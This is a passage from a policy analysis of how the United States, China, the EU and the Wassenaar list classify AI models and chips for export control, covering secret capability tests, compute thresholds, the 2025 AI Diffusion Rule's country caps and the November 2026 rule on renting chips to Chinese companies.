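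The exporter in such a case is probably the company that runs the model, since the user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so the company can be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The company has no reliable way to comply. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about where they are, and an expert may need hours to classify a single answer. Blocking every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would avoid most violations, but would also deny answers to students and engineers everywhere, who could turn to Chinese models instead.

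The June 2026 letter named Anthropic's models and did not mention particular answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS has also said that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and an answer a model hasn't yet given is only potential access. Controls on outputs could therefore support a penalty for a particular answer much more easily than a ban on a whole model.

### Comparing the criteria

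| Criterion | Predictable for the developer? | Close to the real danger? | Easy to evade? | Open to outside checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of the software | Yes, from the published text | For one task only | Yes, by changing one listed feature | Yes, for anyone with the software |
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Loosely | Increasingly, through more efficient methods | Only if the developer publishes the figures |
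| Tested capability | No, because the threshold is secret | Closely, but only for cyberattacks | Yes, by not submitting a model | No |
| Content of outputs | No, because it depends on each answer and user | Closely, if the answer is accurate | Yes, by hiding location or purpose | Partly, since anyone can question a public model |

Criteria based on what a model can do are the closest to the danger, but they also make it hardest to predict whether a model will count as sensitive. A developer knows how much computing power it will use before training begins, but it finds out what the model can do only afterwards, when it has already spent the money. Secrecy about the tests adds to this uncertainty, but some would remain even if the tests were completely public.

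Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because published questions can end up in training data, which was OpenAI's concern about ExploitBench, and might show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most. Officials could still describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its own. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but adding a public, regularly updated threshold for compute or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. This seems a better use of a compute threshold than 4E091 was, because a mistake would put a developer through an unnecessary review rather than deny foreign customers the model.

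Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models too. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. But they are all American, so a foreign government would still have to take the result on trust.

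### What a secret threshold means for foreign buyers

Suppose a hospital group in Indonesia wants to buy the next American model to look for weaknesses in its computer systems. It can't find out whether the model is covered or when it will be available. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns customers of possible delays because of the government's access period of up to 30 days. After that, only trusted partners have the model, for a period that the order doesn't limit.

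A short wait may matter little for most uses, but it matters more for security. American hospitals and banks with early access can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool, while the Indonesian hospitals wait. The Indonesian hospitals may still benefit indirectly, because the order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairing software flaws and distributing the fixes. If an American partner finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker can send the fix to customers everywhere. That won't help with software that only the Indonesian hospitals use, or with mistakes in how they set up their network.

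Unlike 4E091 and the June letter, the framework doesn't exclude anyone by nationality, as far as is publicly known. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US standards agency to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Indonesian hospitals could then check whether they could apply, provided that applicants did not have to be American.

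The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers who take part would be submitting their models to an American intelligence agency for classified evaluation, which could raise security concerns in their own countries and drive the American and foreign AI industries apart. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the shift of decisions about who may use these models from open politics to national security. A foreign government that wants to contest such a decision can't see the threshold and may not know that the NSA has applied it.

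## Do China, Europe and the multilateral lists draw the same lines?

China, Europe and the multilateral lists draw different lines. The Wassenaar list, which many governments copy into their own law, has no entry for general-purpose AI models. The European Union has a compute threshold above which models are subject to safety duties inside the EU, but not to export limits. In October 2026, China proposed export restrictions on models, with criteria that include a model's size, training data and place in world rankings.

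### What the Wassenaar list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia, but not China. South Africa is the only African member, and no South-East Asian country belongs. Most developing countries therefore have no say in the arrangement's control lists, which help to determine what they can import. Members decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The lists bind them politically but not legally, as SIPRI notes, so an entry has no legal effect until a government puts it into its own law.

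For computers, the list uses a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = the sum of W × R over all the processors working together

R is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The list covers computers that score above 70.

This measure suits simulations of weapons or the weather, but AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200 chips at about 296 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which exceeds the limit with either weight. A server with eight of the later B300 chips is at least as good for AI, but it performs only about 10 trillion, because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit capacity to make room for calculations with the short numbers that AI uses. It scores 9 at most,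 so it would need no licence under this measure alone.

The list also has an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits", with no performance threshold. Governments don't seem to have read it as covering Nvidia's data-centre chips, which Chinese companies could generally buy without a licence until 2022.

The closest entry for software, which dates from 2013, covers programs specially designed to create, control or deliver tools that secretly get past a computer's defences. A commercial hacking kit can meet that description, but a general-purpose model that writes the same attack code probably doesn't.

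A model might instead count as "technology". Wassenaar's definition includes technical data, such as "models" and "formulae". SIPRI thinks this could conceivably cover AI algorithms, training data and trained models that a listed item requires, and suggests looking at how developers made the system. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely qualify. A dataset is more likely to qualify if people have selected and labelled it for one job, such as telling types of tank apart. Many arms makers build or commission their own datasets, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

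This approach works poorly for off-the-shelf models. Governments also differ in how strictly they apply the tests, so the same dataset could need a licence in one member country and not in another. Catch-all controls fill part of the gap because they can cover an unlisted model going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo, which excludes most of the world's armies.

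### National lists outside Wassenaar

Russia has vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting the proposed controls on their own. The members can still agree on smaller changes, and they updated the lists, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its December 2025 meeting.

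In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. It gave other governments a reason to do the same by letting exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries with matching controls. Britain had already introduced similar controls that April. The European Commission followed on 8 September 2025 with an update to the EU's dual-use list. The update, which the trade lawyer Helder describes in *EU updates dual use export control list key changes for emerging technologies*, added quantum computers and equipment for making and testing chips, among other things, but no entry for AI models. Helder points out that the EU was listing items that Wassenaar had never formally adopted, and calls the resulting approach among its members fragmented.

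Japan has concentrated on the machines that make chips. In July 2023 it began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Bulletin on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) lists stricter Japanese controls on such equipment in August 2026. These controls can hold back a country trying to build its own chip industry, but may not noticeably affect one that only wants to buy finished chips.

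Governments can agree on lists faster outside Wassenaar, and Russia can't block controls that are partly aimed at it. But India, Mexico and South Africa, which have votes in Wassenaar, have no vote on lists that a smaller group of allies draws up. Exporters and buyers also have to deal with several lists that differ in detail.

### Europe's export list and its AI Act

Regulation 2021/821 gives all EU countries the same list of dual-use items, but national authorities decide on most licences. Under a catch-all provision, they can also require a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. In its 2024 guidance, the Commission suggested that this could cover some facial recognition software. The main danger in these cases is to people in the buyer's own country, so blocking a sale may benefit them.

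The AI Act, a separate EU law, classifies general-purpose models by "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The process works as follows:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
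2. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.
3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its size, training data, test results and number of users.
4. The developer of a designated model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

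None of this requires a licence to export the model. A French developer could send the weights of a model above the threshold to a bank in Kenya without permission, unless the dual-use rules applied for some other reason. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, so the people who could lose access are in the EU. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses that dual-use lists were mainly written to control.

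This makes a low threshold easier to defend than it would be in an export control, although a small company may find the extra testing and paperwork expensive.

### China's catalogue of restricted technologies

China has a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The catalogue is separate from China's list of dual-use items and is based on different laws, those on foreign trade and technology transfer. A technology can therefore be in the catalogue without having any military use.

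China added several AI technologies to its export-control catalogue in August 2020, including speech synthesis and methods for recommending content based on users' data. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. The additions meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. A revision in 2023 cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 but kept the entry covering recommendation methods. Under the deal that took effect in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to a new joint venture instead of selling it. Recommending videos is an odd thing to control on security grounds, although American officials also treated the algorithm as a security risk because they feared that China could use it to influence public opinion.

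The catalogue may soon cover large models too. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in biomedicine and solar power. According to Rong (2026), in *Nowhere to Run, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
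- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

China would also restrict models of any size if they were trained on "important data", and ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have their own thresholds. Rong reports, for example, that planning technology would need a licence if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 smaller tasks with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Technology that coordinates at least 60 agents at once or chooses among at least 200 outside tools would also need a licence if it meets set standards of speed or accuracy. These thresholds measure what a system can do more directly than a count of training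 operations does, but the results will depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

Some entries name a dangerous function. China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry justifies the ban in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026) by saying that armed groups or criminals could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. This reasoning resembles the American case for testing models' hacking ability. The distinction between the two functions is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be able to perform both.

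The top-ten condition has a different purpose. If ten foreign models overtook a Chinese one, the Chinese model could stop meeting the condition without becoming any less dangerous. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. These parts of the draft make sense as ways to protect a technological lead, which is also an aim of American export controls.

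### What foreign customers could still get from China

The draft distinguishes between using a model and receiving its technology. Foreign customers could keep using restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The Chinese side would need to obtain a licence before a foreign customer could run a restricted model in its own data centre. If the Chinese company runs the model abroad on its own cloud, the ministry promises an automatic licence.

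A hospital that can't legally send patient records to another company's servers would therefore face more difficulty than a shop that wants a chatbot.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public. Its restrictions would therefore not apply to the published versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten according to Rong, would also be exempt. The restrictions would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, because it is also above the size threshold and its weights are private.

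Access to new open models is less certain. The ministry says companies releasing AI technology as open source would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they apply. Even so, officials would learn from the applications what a company is about to release, and could stop it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

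Part of the system is already working. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The foreign control rule would have covered Manus, a Chinese-built agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta. China blocked the sale in April 2026. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and quoted by Stan. This wording suggests that the companies received permission, but the announcement describes only registration. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

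The ministry says the revision is not directed at any country, but it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. These would cover technology for training people, sharing know-how and writing common rules. The easier exports could benefit poorer countries and would give them a reason to join an organisation that China leads, much as the United States offers a licence exception to governments that copy its controls.

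China registers generative AI services under separate domestic rules. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The criterion is political influence, and the rules restrict users at home, who can't legally get services the regulator hasn't accepted, including most of the leading American ones.

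### The same model under different rules

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below the one in the Chinese draft. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, and its parameter count is a third of the Chinese size limit. But a closed Chinese model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need an export licence under the draft if it reached the world's top ten, and the EU's presumption wouldn't apply to it.

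The Chinese draft and 4E091, the American entry for model weights, match most closely. Both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, exclude published weights and allow customers to use the model over a network. The United States deleted its entry in November 2026, a month after China published its draft.

The table includes the main American rules for comparison.

| Rule | What it classifies | Criterion | Legal effect | Who can be refused |
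|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip entries | AI chips and computers containing them | Processing power, alone or with performance density | Export licence | Foreign buyers, depending on location, parent company and use |
| US frontier model framework | Closed AI models | Secret tests of cyber capabilities | Voluntary government review and early access for trusted partners | Anyone not chosen as a partner, until general release |
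| Wassenaar list | Arms and dual-use goods, software and technology | Technical parameters or special design | None until a member adopts the entry | Nobody directly |
| EU dual-use regulation | Listed items, and unlisted ones with certain uses | Technical parameters, military use or repression | Export licence | Buyers outside the EU |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Safety duties and possible limits on sale | Users inside the EU |
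| Japan's 2023 equipment controls | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment | Technical parameters | Export licence | Foreign chipmakers |
| China's export catalogue, 2026 draft | Models, agents, computing clusters and other AI technology | Size, training compute, rank, data or function | Ban or export licence, with registration already required | Foreign buyers of the technology or of the company that owns it |
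| China's generative AI rules | AI services for the public | Possible influence on public opinion | Security assessment and filing before launch | Users in mainland China |

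## How did the United States sort countries in 2025?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that classified countries, whereas the lists compared so far mostly classify products. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave every country one of three levels of access to advanced AI chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It is still a useful comparison for the deals that followed because it specified how many chips most countries could have.

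### Three groups and one cap

The rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips, those in part (a) of entry 3A090, to the whole world. The country groups differed in how easily a buyer could get a licence or buy the chips without one.

| Group | Members | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group, if they certify that they will follow the rules on use and resale |
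| Middle | All countries in neither of the other groups | Licences normally approved until the country reaches its cap, then denied |
| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Licences normally denied, whatever the quantity |

The embargoed group is older than the controls on AI chips and has little to do with them. It includes Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan as well as China and Russia.

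A company's home country mattered as well as the location of its data centre. A Swiss company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified for the top group's exemption, because Switzerland was in the middle group.

The cap for each middle country was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. With about 15,800 TPP per H100, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100 chips

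A country that bought newer chips would have been allowed fewer of them, for example about 22,000 B200s. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the limit, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting.

In January 2025 this was a lot of computing power. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS said the policy would let middle countries develop any model short of the frontier. But the cap was fixed for three years, while BIS expected leading developers to keep increasing their computing power severalfold each year. By 2027, a model trained with the same allowance would have been much less competitive.

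The cap also didn't depend on population, so Malta would have been allowed one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000. Because BIS planned to approve licences until a country's total reached the cap, one large buyer could have used up most of the allowance before universities or smaller companies applied.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

If BIS had added more countries to the list, as it did in 2023, Chinese subsidiaries might simply have moved their purchases elsewhere. A worldwide requirement would let officials see where large orders were going and examine the suspicious ones.

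BIS also accepted that foreign companies needed many chips for the world to get the full benefit of AI, and thought American developers might need to build large data centres abroad. So it tried to restrict only the largest clusters and the most advanced closed weights. It expected that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give it time to understand the risks of each generation of models.

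Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave a broader aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). He said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". This aim helps to explain the cap, because a limit on reliable buyers makes more sense as a way to preserve an American lead than as a way to prevent diversion to China. To address diversion alone, BIS could have checked each buyer and let reliable ones have as many chips as they wanted.

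### Which criteria put a country in the middle group?

No criterion put a country in the middle group directly. A country ended up there if it was not under an arms embargo and had not made the list of allies. BIS gave two conditions for the top group:

1. the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology;
2. the country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

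The first condition is fairly clear, although BIS gave no minimum standard. The second is very vague. In explaining its choice, BIS listed the countries that met the conditions but did not say where Poland, Portugal or Switzerland had fallen short. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the top group as allies that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's, especially on export controls. That description fits Japan and the Netherlands, which restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, better than it fits Ireland or Spain.

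BIS also did not say how a country could move up to a less restricted tier. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended telling middle countries that promotion was possible, partly so that the policy would look less like a permanent exclusion of the Global South. It advised against publishing the exact requirements, because that would weaken the US government's bargaining position. Without them, middle countries would have had to guess which reforms were worth making.

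### Ways around the cap

Small orders did not count towards the cap. A buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it was within the limit. Buyers could use this exception unless they or their parent company were located in an embargoed country. The limit was far higher than most universities or start-ups need. The Carnegie Endowment worried that a smuggler could set up several shell companies and buy the full amount through each, and suggested lowering the limit to about 300 chips.

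A government could also get its country's cap raised to as much as 100,000 H100s by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) had a space to list these countries, but it was still empty in late February 2025.

Data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance as "validated end users" could obtain the largest quantities of chips. Operators based in the top group could apply for a single approval covering every country that was not under an embargo. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the top group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States.

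Operators based in middle countries needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Each approved operator then had its own limit, which did not count against the country's cap:

| Period | Limit per operator, per country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,690 million | 170,000 |
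| End of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS intended these limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. A single approved company could have had six times as many chips by 2027 as all buyers under its country's ordinary cap combined.

Approved operators had to meet demanding conditions, which are set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the legal text in a database of AI policy documents. They had to meet a version of the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with yearly outside checks, and report their chips to BIS twice a year. They also had to remove any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment and have no ties to the Chinese military. Operators from middle countries had to give BIS lists of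 their customers, and their governments needed an arrangement with the US government.

This could have meant replacing much of the network at a company in Indonesia or Brazil that already used Huawei equipment. A small operator might not have been able to afford the security work. The route past the cap would therefore have suited large, well-funded companies whose governments were willing to side with the United States on technology.

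### Who objected?

The middle group included 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Members of the parliament objected that this split the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely between member states. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the limits could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

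Switzerland had a similar complaint. Swissinfo reported that the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, found the decision hard to understand because the United States benefited from Swiss research on its chips, and that Switzerland later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms. India and Israel also complained about being placed in the middle group. India had the strongest practical case, since the Carnegie Endowment expected it to reach the cap quickly, while most countries would not have come close.

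Chip makers had the most money at stake. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which submitted formal comments in April, had also protested against the rule, although it accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But it noted that the rule's complexity had worried America's partners, and urged the government to design controls it could enforce.

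### Would middle countries have turned to China?

Critics predicted that the rule would drive the middle group of countries to Chinese suppliers. An essay in From the New World argued that American companies could not adapt their products to Nairobi, Jakarta or Bogotá if they could not run models there. It predicted that Chinese companies would learn what local customers wanted, spread their costs over more customers and become the default choice, as it said they had with 5G mobile networks.

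The essay overstates the limits on models. American companies could have stored even the most advanced weights in middle countries without a licence if the data centres were secure enough and belonged to a company based in the top group. Local companies could also have used the models through an API. The essay's argument is stronger for a local company that wanted to keep a closed American model on its own servers, which the rule would normally have prevented.

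For chips, the forecast depended on China having enough good ones to sell. In 2025 it did not have enough even for its own developers. A middle country that reached its cap would probably have rented computing power abroad or waited, at least at first. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, because the rule would have given Chinese chip makers customers who could not buy elsewhere.

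Chinese models could spread much faster, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on chips they already have. The rule exempted open weights, so the popularity of Chinese models in developing countries is poor evidence for the forecast. Nobody could test the forecast because the rule never took full effect.

### From caps to country-by-country deals

When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It also issued guidance on preventing diversion, described in Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A government plan later that year named the replacement "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide", according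 to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. The old rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and companies were unsure which parts of it still applied.

Meanwhile, the administration made separate agreements with the Gulf states, where exports of advanced chips had required American licences since 2023. On 15 May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would reportedly have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and keep the chips from being diverted. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least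 as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The security promises resemble the rule's conditions, but the investment promise does nothing to keep chips out of China. Like the fee on H200 sales, it is part of a commercial bargain, and few middle countries could afford to match it.

The chips took longer to arrive than the announcements suggested. Microsoft received licences for its data centres in the UAE in September 2025. The Emirati and Saudi governments had the president's personal attention but still waited six months for approvals for their own companies. In November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that officials lacked the capacity to negotiate dozens of such deals.

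The administration also wanted to sell complete AI systems, not just chips. In May, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) had argued that America's lead was fragile and that the country should export such systems. In July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), a full package includes hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for areas such as healthcare and farming.

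A hospital system or farm ministry without its own engineers might find such a package more useful than an allowance of chips. Kennedy (2026) argues in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that many emerging markets lack both access to models and the preparation to use AI. But the packages must comply with export controls, so a buyer may still need a licence. The order also did not promise any country a minimum quantity.

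The department's October 2025 notice about the programme drew 238 comments (Federal Register, 2025). There is still little public evidence that the programme has given any middle country chips it could not otherwise have bought.

### Who got more than the caps would have allowed?

The Gulf states got more than the rule would have allowed in 2025, though how much more depends on which of its limits is used for comparison. G42 and Humain each got 35,000 GB300s. A GB300 scores about 60,000 TPP, based on its speed with 4-bit numbers, so each company's total was 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times the ordinary cap for a whole country, and more than an approved local operator could have had at the end of 2025. By April 2026 the operator limit would have risen to 2.7 billion TPP, so either company could have had as many chips under the rule if BIS had approved it.

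The larger plan for the UAE would have gone well beyond the rule. G42's share was 100,000 chips a year. If all were GB300s, each year's supply would total 6 billion TPP, more than the rule allowed an operator to accumulate by 2027. The American companies' share would also have been hard to fit under the 7 per cent limit, because to put 400,000 chips in the UAE they would have needed about 5.7 million of the same kind worldwide. These are amounts the UAE might import, and the approvals known from 2025 were far smaller.

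Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, India, Poland, Switzerland and most other middle countries generally went back to buying advanced chips without a licence, and they didn't have to negotiate a deal to do so. India gained the most, because it was likely to need more than the cap of 50,000 H100s. The end of the cap made almost no difference to a country with one small data centre.

Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also bought chips without a licence until the November 2026 rule. They faced no cap for eighteen months, but when the policy changed they had no published allowance to rely on. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted in 2025 that controlling one set of countries at a time would move smuggling elsewhere and lead to further rounds of controls.

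Small buyers in countries that already needed licences, such as those in Central Asia, may have been worse off when BIS returned to the earlier system. Under the rule, a university there could have bought a few hundred H100s with a certificate and no licence. The earlier system had no such exception for data-centre chips, and a university has little to offer Washington in exchange for one.

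## What does the November 2026 chip rule change for third countries?

Most companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could buy advanced AI chips without a licence until 19 November 2026. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. It has two main parts. The first applies worldwide and requires a licence for chips that a data centre will use to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The second requires a licence for advanced chips going to the five countries, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

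The November 2026 rule is an "interim final" rule, which means BIS put it into force first and asked for comments afterwards. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the US government's term for it.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Before the rule, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that its rules didn't cover computing power provided over a network, so they didn't stop a Malaysian data centre from renting H100s to a company in Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a "path of least resistance" around the limits on chip exports.

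In one case, reported by The Wall Street Journal in June 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre.

The seller of the chips now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that comes to:

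12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

The same limit allows about 330 of the newer B200s or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the limit. If each server in the Malaysian case held eight H100s, the Chinese company was renting about three times the limit.

A customer could still do useful work below the threshold. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A run of 10^26 operations, the figure US officials once used to identify the most advanced models, would take more than ten years on the same chips. The limit therefore seems well placed if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips.

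A Chinese developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a unit. Ten unconnected operators might each remain below the limit, but using them would not help much with training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work better for running a finished model, since one server or a small group can handle each user's question separately. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use.

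Sellers and data centres have to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. They can't avoid the rule by ignoring warning signs, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. But the nationality of some AI companies is hard to determine. Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore, might not count as Chinese under a test based on headquarters and parent company. A test that covered every company with Chinese founders would shut out many that really have left China.

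The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts doesn't apply. Morrison Foerster notes that even an owner who had no part in the original sale must get a licence when the use of the chips changes. A Thai company that buys a second-hand data centre should therefore check the existing customers before it signs.

BIS will review applications case by case. As a result, a Chinese company that can't expect a licence for H200s in its own data centre in Malaysia may have a better chance of using the same chips if a Malaysian operator owns them and applies.

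The rule also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips don't have to be exported. The pending Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, expects cloud companies to need stricter checks on foreign customers, especially those with possible ties to China. Unless the bill becomes law or some other restriction applies, an operator in Virginia may be able to serve a large Chinese customer without the licence that a competitor in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, would need.

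### Existing customers and the exemption for online shops

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027. They depend on BIS to decide in time, and the Gulf states' six-month wait in 2025 suggests it may not.

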